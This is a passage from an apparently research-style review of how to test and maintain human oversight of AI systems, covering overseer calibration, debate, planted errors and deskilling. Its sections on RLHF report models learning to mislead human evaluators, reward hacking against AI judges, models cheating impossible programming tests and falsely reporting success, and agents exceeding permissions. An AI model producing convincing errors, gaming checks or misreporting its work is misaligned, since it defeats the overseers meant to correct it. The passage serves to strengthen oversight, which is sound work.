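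People also overestimated how often the models were right, at least on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions with a wide spread of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% of them right, and participants may have reasonably expected better. But the choice of questions does not explain why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the two apart.

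Both gaps narrowed when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, for instance by opening with "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this by selecting the matching cases from their data afterwards. People's own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because recognising that an answer is doubtful does not give them a better one. An overseer could still use the warning by passing the case to someone who knows more. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

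An explanation that leaves something out can be worse than none. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, most assertions came with an AI-written comment. Comments that omitted one of the assertion's conditions raised average confidence from 3.99 out of 5, the average without a comment, to 4.25. Accuracy was 54% with these comments and 63% with none. That difference may be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with these comments than with ones that described the assertion exactly.

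Seeing an AI's confidence level can change how confident people are in their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict strangers' incomes, first alone for 40 cases, then with an AI that stated its confidence for 40, then alone for another 40. People's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. The effect was weaker when people were told immediately whether each decision was right, but overseers rarely get such immediate feedback at work.

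People may also misjudge how much they use an aid. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. To learn whether overseers form their own view before using the aid, an organisation should therefore check the software's logs as well as ask them.

### Training and recalibrating overseers

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to improve people's calibration: asking them to consider why the opposite answer might be right, asking them to think of each decision as a bet, and giving them feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy. People found considering the opposite more demanding and liked it less, so feedback is easier to use at work.

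When Ma and colleagues then added an AI adviser, people who had received calibration training performed better than those who had not. They rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice about as often. People who learn that their judgement is weaker than they thought have more reason to defer to an adviser, but deferring helps only when the adviser is right. Calibration training therefore cannot replace practice at catching the adviser's mistakes.

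The amount and kind of feedback probably matter. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw the results of only three tasks, far too few to reveal how often they were right at each level of confidence. A training programme could use a hundred or more cases with known answers and show overseers a chart of their accuracy at each confidence level. The tester should then measure calibration on new cases without feedback, with and without the aid. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites evidence that people who practise with support overestimate their understanding when they later face a test without it.

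If the organisation rewards good confidence ratings, the Brier score is a suitable basis, because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an overseer believes a verdict has a chance *p* of being right but states a confidence of *r*. The score they should expect is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

which is lowest when r equals p. Many simpler schemes reward exaggeration. If the penalty were just the distance between confidence and outcome, someone who believed a verdict was 70% likely to be right would do best by claiming 100%. Even a sound incentive may not be enough, though. The participants in Fernandes and colleagues' main comparison expected a bonus for estimating their scores accurately, and they still overestimated them by almost four points.

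An organisation can also correct an overseer's stated confidence without retraining the overseer. If Ruth is right 70% of the time when she says she is 90% confident, whoever uses her verdicts can read 90% as 70%. This fixes her calibration but doesn't improve her resolution, so her corrected confidence is only as useful as Tom's.

Training sets cause a further problem, because they usually contain far more flawed items than real work. Take again the overseer who catches 80% of flaws and wrongly objects to 10% of sound items:

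| Share of items that are flawed | Objections that are right | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, in training | 89% | 82% |
| 1%, at work | 7% | 99.8% |

An overseer who learned in training to be 89% confident in an objection would be badly overconfident at work, and too hesitant about approvals. If the overseer's skill and readiness to object stay the same, the tester can convert the figures by using odds:

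odds that an objection is right at work = odds in training × (odds of a flaw at work / odds of a flaw in training).

In this example, the odds in training are 8 to 1. The odds of a flaw fall from 1 to 1/99, so the new odds are 8/99, a probability of about 7%. Overseers should know roughly how common flaws are in the work they review, and practise on a realistic mix before they start.

### Weighting ratings by confidence

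AISI lists as an open question whether developers can align models better by giving more weight to confident ratings. They could give less weight to choices a rater is less sure of, or to raters who are poorly calibrated. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a training method that gives little weight to low-confidence labels. However, those labels come from a small AI model, and human confidence may be a poorer guide.

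In the simplest case, several overseers give independent yes-or-no verdicts, and flawed and sound items are equally common. If each person's confidence *p* is well calibrated, and they are equally accurate on flawed and sound items, the best weight for a verdict is

ln[p / (1 − p)].

A verdict at 90% then has a weight of 2.20 and one at 60% has a weight of 0.41, so one person at 90% outweighs five who disagree at 60%. This is correct if that person is right 90% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, their weight should be 0.85, which is enough to outweigh two of the others but not three. Weighting may therefore do worse than a plain majority vote when the most confident people are also the most overconfident.

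Another danger is that overseers who share an aid may be mistaken for independent judges. If three independent overseers are each 90% confident that an item is sound, the odds that it is sound are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If all three have copied the aid's displayed confidence, there is only one judgement, and the odds are 9 to 1. The drift that Li and colleagues found in people's income predictions makes this mistake likely even when overseers think they are judging for themselves. One safeguard is to record each person's verdict and confidence before they see the aid, although this takes longer and may change how they respond to its advice.

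Weighting ratings by confidence can also distort what a model learns. Overseers may be rightly unsure about subtle security flaws and certain about spelling mistakes, so a model trained on their weighted ratings would learn more about spelling than about security. Overseers may also start to claim more confidence than they have if they find that their less confident ratings count for less, or that escalating a case makes extra work.

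*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes that developers give less weight to raters who contradict themselves and to items whose answers change with the wording of the question. These weights would not depend on stated confidence. This approach could discard some good ratings, and it would not remove errors that raters make consistently.

Before adopting any weights, a tester can check whether they improve results on cases with known answers. In the coding-agent experiment, weighting each attempt at a silent defect by the participant's confidence rating would have lowered the failure rate only from 61% to 59%.

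## Testing against errors that look convincing

Asking overseers how sure they are gives little protection against errors that look like sound work, because people can accept these errors with full confidence. Training a system on human approval can make such errors a larger share of the ones overseers see, because it discourages only the errors that people notice. The catch rate in a test on ordinary errors will then overstate the share of the trained system's errors that overseers would catch.

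### How training on approval selects errors

Suppose a system makes 100 errors and overseers catch 80 of them. If training the system removes those 80, overseers will catch none of the 20 that remain, although they are as skilled as before. The system has still improved, because it makes fewer errors and the same 20 get past the overseers. The danger is that someone will apply the old 80% catch rate to the new system and expect overseers to catch 16 of the 20.

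In practice, luck affects whether an overseer notices an error. Suppose 80 of the errors are obvious, with a 95% chance that an overseer catches each one, and 20 are subtle, with a 20% chance. Overseers again catch 80 on average, 76 obvious and 4 subtle. If training removes whatever they caught, about 4 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones remain, and overseers would catch about 7 of these 20, or 35%. In general, if *m* is the average chance of catching an error and *v* is the variance of that chance from one error to another,

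catch rate after training = m − v / (1 − m).

If every error is equally easy to catch, *v* is 0 and the catch rate stays the same. The catch rate falls furthest when overseers always catch some errors and never catch others.

A tester can estimate this drop without training anything. One group of overseers reviews a set of errors, and a second, equally skilled group reviews only the errors that the first group missed. In the example, the first group would catch 80% and the second 35%.

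Selection alone never adds errors. But training may also reward a system for making wrong answers look right, and more errors can then get past overseers.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this second effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on human approval. The study used two small models, one that chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and one that wrote Python programs.

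Human ratings are too slow and expensive to use at every step of training, so developers usually train against an automatic substitute. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried one model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the substitute was a check that the program passed the two easiest tests, because human reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

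People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged story answers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. None of them had an AI aid.

| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
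|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

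Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained models and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the extra errors. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, and the rise was not limited to a few gullible people. The trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments, and their wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

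Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had separated good code from bad almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on their model. Human overseers may show the same gap, so a tester should not assume that people who catch deliberately planted flaws will also catch flaws that training has produced.

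### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the training was unrealistic. The software had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The substitute for human raters was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Training under these conditions can teach a model to be persuasive but not to be correct. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

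Chandna and colleagues then reran the version that used general preferences, this time with the full stories and a newer model that could reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the cut stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up.

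*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that many developers have to shorten long inputs, and that a rater who never sees the story resembles real raters, who have no time to check a long source.

Given this critique, the percentages in the table are a poor forecast of what would happen in a well-run training process. The critique matters less for the problem that AISI describes, in which raters do lack the knowledge to check an expert system's work. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they did not repeat the tests with people. Their retrained model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people would catch more or fewer of those errors than they did before training.

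Later evidence that training can teach a model to fool its judge comes from work with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a model their team at Google DeepMind trained against an AI judge in 2026 learned to get high rewards for answers that did not deserve them. A person might not be fooled by the same answers.

### Automated research and its reviewers

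Bowkis and colleagues, at AISI, apply the selection argument to a plan for making future AI safe. Under this plan, AI agents would do a growing share of alignment research, and people would review it. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that errors in such research may be concentrated where the reviewers are weakest, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

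Reviewers may miss errors in AI agents' research for several reasons. Selection can favor errors that look convincing, and agents can make mistakes that no human researcher would make. Some of their arguments may also be too unfamiliar for people to follow. Because agents produce research quickly, reviewers would be under pressure to hurry.

Reviewers could also go wrong when they combine studies that are individually sound. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and reviewers may not know which ones.

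In most sciences, later results expose errors that once looked convincing. Physicists once believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but experiments eventually led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not get this chance, because developers could release a dangerous model based on a mistaken assessment before anyone found the mistake.

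The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how errors in AI-written safety research are distributed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible programming tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They add that reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the figures are evidence that models misbehave on hard tasks, not that people fail to notice. The argument is also weaker wherever developers can train on something besides approval, such as a proof checker or experimental results, because these penalise errors whether or not they look convincing to people.

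### Aids that miss the same errors

An AI aid could catch errors that people miss, unless it tends to miss the same errors as the system being overseen. Two models trained on the same text may have learned the same false claims, and a model that made a mistake while writing an answer may repeat it while checking the answer.

Suppose a person working alone catches half of a system's errors. An aid that catches 80% of them, independently of the person, would leave only 10% undetected, as long as the person acts on every correct warning. If the aid catches only 40% because it is prone to the same mistakes as the system, 30% would go undetected. Testing the aid on another system's errors would not have revealed this lower catch rate.

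Models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two closely related Llama models did so in 97% of those cases. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. More accurate aids may therefore be less independent of the systems they check.

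Buying the aid from a different company offers only limited protection. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction even if they have nothing in common. But *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar problem when AI models judged whether answers were correct, a task where surprise plays no part. The best panel of three small AI judges scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

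An aid can be useful even if it is related to the system it checks. OpenAI's CriticGPT caught many bugs in code from ChatGPT, a closely related model. Finding a fault can be easier than avoiding it, especially for a model trained to look for faults. A tester can measure how much the aid's blind spots overlap with the system's by giving the aid two sets of errors that experts consider equally hard to spot, one from that system and one from an unrelated system. If the aid catches clearly fewer errors from the first set, it probably shares some of the system's blind spots.

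The selection effect also applies to aided overseers. If raters use an aid during training, the errors that survive will be those that both the rater and the aid miss. The same raters with the same aid would then struggle to find those errors in a later test, so the tester needs some cases whose answers come from a source not used in training.

### Debate as a remedy

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 partly to deal with convincing errors. If one AI system argues for a wrong answer, its opponent can win by exposing the flaw, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. This works only if the opponent recognises the error, which it may not do if both debaters are copies of one model, and the judge recognises that the opponent is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from AISI, accordingly lists good human input among debate's requirements.

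The first experiments with people were discouraging. According to Carro and colleagues, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about stories they could not read in full. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with experienced debaters. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, Julian Michael says the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Judges were more accurate and better calibrated after a debate than after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. However, the judges started with no strong opinions, and the experiment covered only one kind of task.

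In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates between AI models, again with a text hidden from the judges. They found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Recchia and colleagues found the opposite effect with a single persuasive adviser. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so were right less often.

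Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had strong views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Participants could question the AI in both. Splitting the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser was right gives these results:

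| Kind of session | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

When the single adviser was wrong, about half of the people who had started with the right answer gave it up. Debate offered strong protection against this, but people did better with a correct adviser than with a debate. An adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have produced more correct verdicts than debate, assuming people responded to it the same way however often it was right. Whether debate is worth using therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its convincing mistakes would do.

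Debate beat the single adviser by 15 percentage points among people who accepted the consensus. Among sceptics the difference was about five points and not statistically significant. Debate also led to better-calibrated confidence, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for the single adviser. Recchia and colleagues found the opposite in their first experiment, where people who read an argument for each answer before questioning the AI had worse Brier scores than people who did not (0.376 against 0.329). But two written arguments are much less than a full debate, and the AI in the comparison group was usually right.

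Carro and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as debater and gave it no hidden text. Accuracy rose with debate, as it had for Rahman and colleagues, and taking a majority vote among several judges after the debate raised it from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting the judges discuss the question together made no difference. People's confidence was of some use, since 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those held with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but the other quarter of these confident verdicts were wrong even after people had heard both sides.

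In these studies, debate helped people most clearly when the debaters could see evidence the judge could not, or when the alternative was a single adviser who was often wrong. Brief exchanges, such as Recchia and colleagues' paired arguments and Google DeepMind's one-round debate, produced no overall gain.

The way debaters present their case also affects verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Changing the style of one side's argument moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points, whether it was right or wrong. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first but only 41% when it spoke second, so testers should balance the speaking order. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those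 who gave other reasons. Asking judges to name the evidence they relied on might therefore help, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

Results with AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that adding an opponent during training made the judge harder to fool, and that an extra round of rebuttal helped a weakened judge more than a normal one. Debate may be most useful to a judge who can follow the arguments but could not have found the flaw alone. No comparable experiment has trained debaters against human judges and then checked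 whether people became easier to mislead.

### Building the test

A test for convincing errors needs cases that competent people accepted as sound and that a stronger check later showed to be wrong. The overseers taking the test should not be the people who first accepted the work. Some of the sound items in the test should look odd.

For research work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using either a form of sandwiching or finished research projects whose results are too recent for the model to have seen. They also propose exercises in which one team hides errors in a collection of research and another team looks for them with AI help.

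The aid should sometimes be wrong too, without any signal that distinguishes those cases, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. The tester can then report catch rates separately for each combination of error and aid, as in this invented example:

| | Aid flags the error | Aid misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 95% caught | 60% caught |
| Convincing errors | 80% caught | 10% caught |

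Suppose an aid flags 90% of ordinary errors and 30% of convincing ones, and overseers catch exactly the errors it flags. If nine in ten errors are ordinary, overseers catch 84% overall. If training the overseen model reverses the mix, so that nine in ten are convincing, they catch 36%, although neither they nor the aid has changed.

The tester has to deliberately collect convincing errors that the aid misses, because a random sample will contain few of them. With the original mix, a test of 100 errors would include about seven, too few to tell a catch rate of 10% from one of 40%.

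## Repeating the measurement once the oversight is in use

Even a test that includes convincing errors covers only particular overseers, using one version of an aid on one mix of cases. All of these change once the oversight is in use. Overseers gain experience, as Google DeepMind's fact-checkers did before its later experiments, or they tire and begin to skim. Developers update the overseen system and the aid, which can also change the score someone gets by copying the aid. The work may move to a new subject or language. If the overseen system improves, flaws become rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of flaws when they are rare.

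An organisation has to repeat the measurement once the oversight is in use. It can do so without interrupting the work by planting errors among the real items that overseers review. Many airports already test their screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray scans of real bags.

### Long sessions and rare flaws

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace psychological research on attention during long watches to Mackworth's 1948 experiments, which found that people became less likely to notice brief signals the longer they watched. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, this decline usually appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during half an hour of monotonous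 work.

A fall in detections can come from lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites research attributing much of the decline to a higher criterion. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity and criterion reliably. An organisation that records only how many errors its overseers catch also cannot tell which of the two caused a fall.

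The signals in those experiments were brief, so the results apply most directly to someone watching an AI agent as it acts. Most of the overseers discussed so far review finished work, which stays on the screen until they decide. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for doctors who read scans. Their task is difficult because cases are rare. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it.

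People can miss a larger share of targets simply because targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If overseers of AI responded in the same way, a test in which half the items were flawed would suggest a catch rate of 93%, but the rate at work would be 70% if only 1% of items there were flawed. The experiment used pictures, so the effect could be larger or smaller for prose or code. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, so it is not confined to beginners.

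The effect is also hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

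### False weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of baggage, and they almost never see a real bomb. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. The system records each response and calculates a hit rate for each screener.

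Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The average hit rate at the airport they studied was 88%, and earlier studies elsewhere found rates of about 80% to 90%.

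Screeners with a high hit rate on projected weapons may not find real ones as often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners, whereas a hit rate of 88% on projected weapons means a miss rate of 12%. The figures come from different studies, so the gap does not measure how misleading projection is, but it is a reason to check results from projection against another kind of test.

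Screeners can sometimes tell that an image has been projected. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 24% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide it. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images. The rate was 65% when the weapon appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a bag.

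These raters knew that every image contained a projected weapon and had spent an hour learning what the faults look like, so screeners at work probably notice fewer faults. When the raters first gave a general impression, they judged only 14% of the images to look artificial. Still, a screener who learns to look for signs of editing could get a good hit rate while paying less attention to weapons. Repetition could have a similar effect, because each stored weapon appeared about 376 times a year on average across the airport.

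If an organisation plants errors in AI outputs, overseers might recognise them by their writing style or file timestamps, or remember them from last month. The organisation can occasionally ask overseers which items they thought were planted and compare their guesses with the record. It should also count each overseer's false alarms on ordinary items.

### Whether planted errors change the work

Planting errors may make overseers better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T, and students got no feedback on those trials. Students found a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T and gave feedback after each extra trial.

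Later experiments had two possible targets, T and O. When all the extra trials contained the same target, people found more of that target in the ordinary trials but no more of the other. In a version with eye tracking, four in five of the extra trials contained one target and the rest contained the other. The hit rate on ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. People did not inspect significantly more items before concluding that a target was absent, but they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen more often in the extra trials. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

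False alarms stayed rare throughout, which Becker and colleagues take as evidence of higher sensitivity, not just a lower criterion. That conclusion is uncertain because a small change in criterion is hard to detect when there are almost no false alarms, and because the earlier experiment with bursts of targets did find more false alarms.

The lack of benefit for the other target is the more important result for an organisation. If it plants only wrong calculations, its overseers may get better at finding those but still miss omissions, and their scores would rise without showing this. Planting errors may also not be the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

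### How fast live seeding gives an answer

Suppose an overseer reviews 200 items a day, and 1% of the ordinary items are flawed. If the organisation also seeds errors in 1% of the items, the overseer meets two seeded errors a day. Reaching 59, the number needed to show a miss rate below about 5% if the overseer misses none, takes about 30 working days, or six weeks. More frequent seeding is faster but makes flaws much more common than they would otherwise be:

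| Share of items seeded | Seeded errors a day | Working days to reach 59 | Share of all items that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.5 | 118 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 2 | 30 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 10 | 6 | 6.0% |
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 10.9% |

Even a 1% seeding rate may be high. If only one ordinary item in 1,000 is flawed, seeding 1% makes flaws 11 times as common, and the measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues. An organisation that seeds heavily for a week and then stops should expect its overseers to miss a larger share of flaws afterwards than they did in the test. Steady, light seeding avoids this problem and may help people catch real errors of the same kinds.

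When only a few errors are seeded each week, a decline in an overseer's reliability takes weeks to detect. If an overseer's miss rate rises from 5% to 20%, the overseer still has an 11% chance of catching all ten errors seeded in a week. An overseer whose miss rate stays at 5% has a 40% chance of missing at least one. A manager who reacted to every weekly figure would therefore often retrain overseers whose reliability had not declined.

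Ten overseers who each review 200 items a day would between them see 59 seeded errors in three days. Their pooled results can reveal a fault that affects everyone, such as a bad update to the aid, but each person will have seen only about six of the errors, too few to identify a weak overseer. The organisation can check pooled results every few days and individual results every six weeks.

Live seeding also requires a way to withdraw planted errors. For example, if an overseer approves a program with a planted bug, the system must stop that program before anyone runs it. Where this is impossible, or where overseers review too few items, the organisation can periodically give them a separate test set instead, although they will know that they are being tested.

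### Loss of unaided skill

Seeding with the aid switched on can't show whether overseers are losing the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

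*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, explains why AI may not have caused the fall. Nobody assigned doctors or periods at random, so a trend over time, a change in the patients or the season could also account for it. The season is a plausible explanation because Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, dates the research to between September 2021 and March 2022, which puts the months without AI mostly in autumn and the months with it mostly in winter. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, but adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody recorded.

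A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
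|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found significantly more with AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the confidence interval for experienced doctors included a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study lasted long enough for the less experienced doctors to have improved through ordinary practice, and some of them did few procedures in the last phase.

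The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking growths, which could become a habit.

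The Polish situation is closer to that of an overseer whose aid fails one afternoon. To prepare for this, an organisation can switch the aid off for a small random share of cases. It can then compare overseers' results on those cases with a measurement from before they had the aid. Introducing the aid to different teams in different months would help separate its effect from seasonal effects.

### What overseers do at work

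In most of the experiments described so far, people knew their task was to judge an answer and had time set aside to do it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, mostly experienced programmers, who used AI agents in their jobs. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they had given it small tasks.

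They also took shortcuts when reviewing. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others glanced over summaries and changes. The developers tended to trust the agent when they did not know a programming library or language. One felt safer when two different agents agreed. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, so other workplaces may differ. But a laboratory test that makes people read every line would miss failures that these shortcuts allow. A more realistic seeded error would be code that departs from the approved plan but passes its tests.

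Agents also ask for permission to do things such as running a command or changing a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions:

| How respondents described their own behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
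| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |
| Sometimes reduce or skip reviewing the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

Because people described their own behaviour, the true share who have become less careful is probably higher. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure of 93% for how often users of the coding agent Claude Code approve its permission requests. This does not show that the users are careless, since most requests may be harmless. Better evidence comes from another study they cite, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the ones that went beyond what the agent should have done.

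Time pressure can also affect how carefully people review. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described generating code, testing it and shipping it without reading it. An organisation that tests its overseers only on quiet days will not learn how they behave under a deadline. Since people pay more attention to requests that look dangerous, the seeded cases should include harmful requests that look routine.

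Oversight can also become dull and discouraging. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course. Besides teaching, each tutor reviewed at least five student conversations with an AI learning assistant each week and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor rated themselves more capable over time, as people usually do with practice, and some felt less capable. The tutors also had no agreed standard, and one noticed judging the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another.

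In week 9, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose conversations by features such as length, share examples with each other and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. Afterwards, all but one of the tutors felt more capable, although they remained unsure whether their work mattered. With eight people, no comparison group and several changes at once, the study can't establish which change helped. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught.

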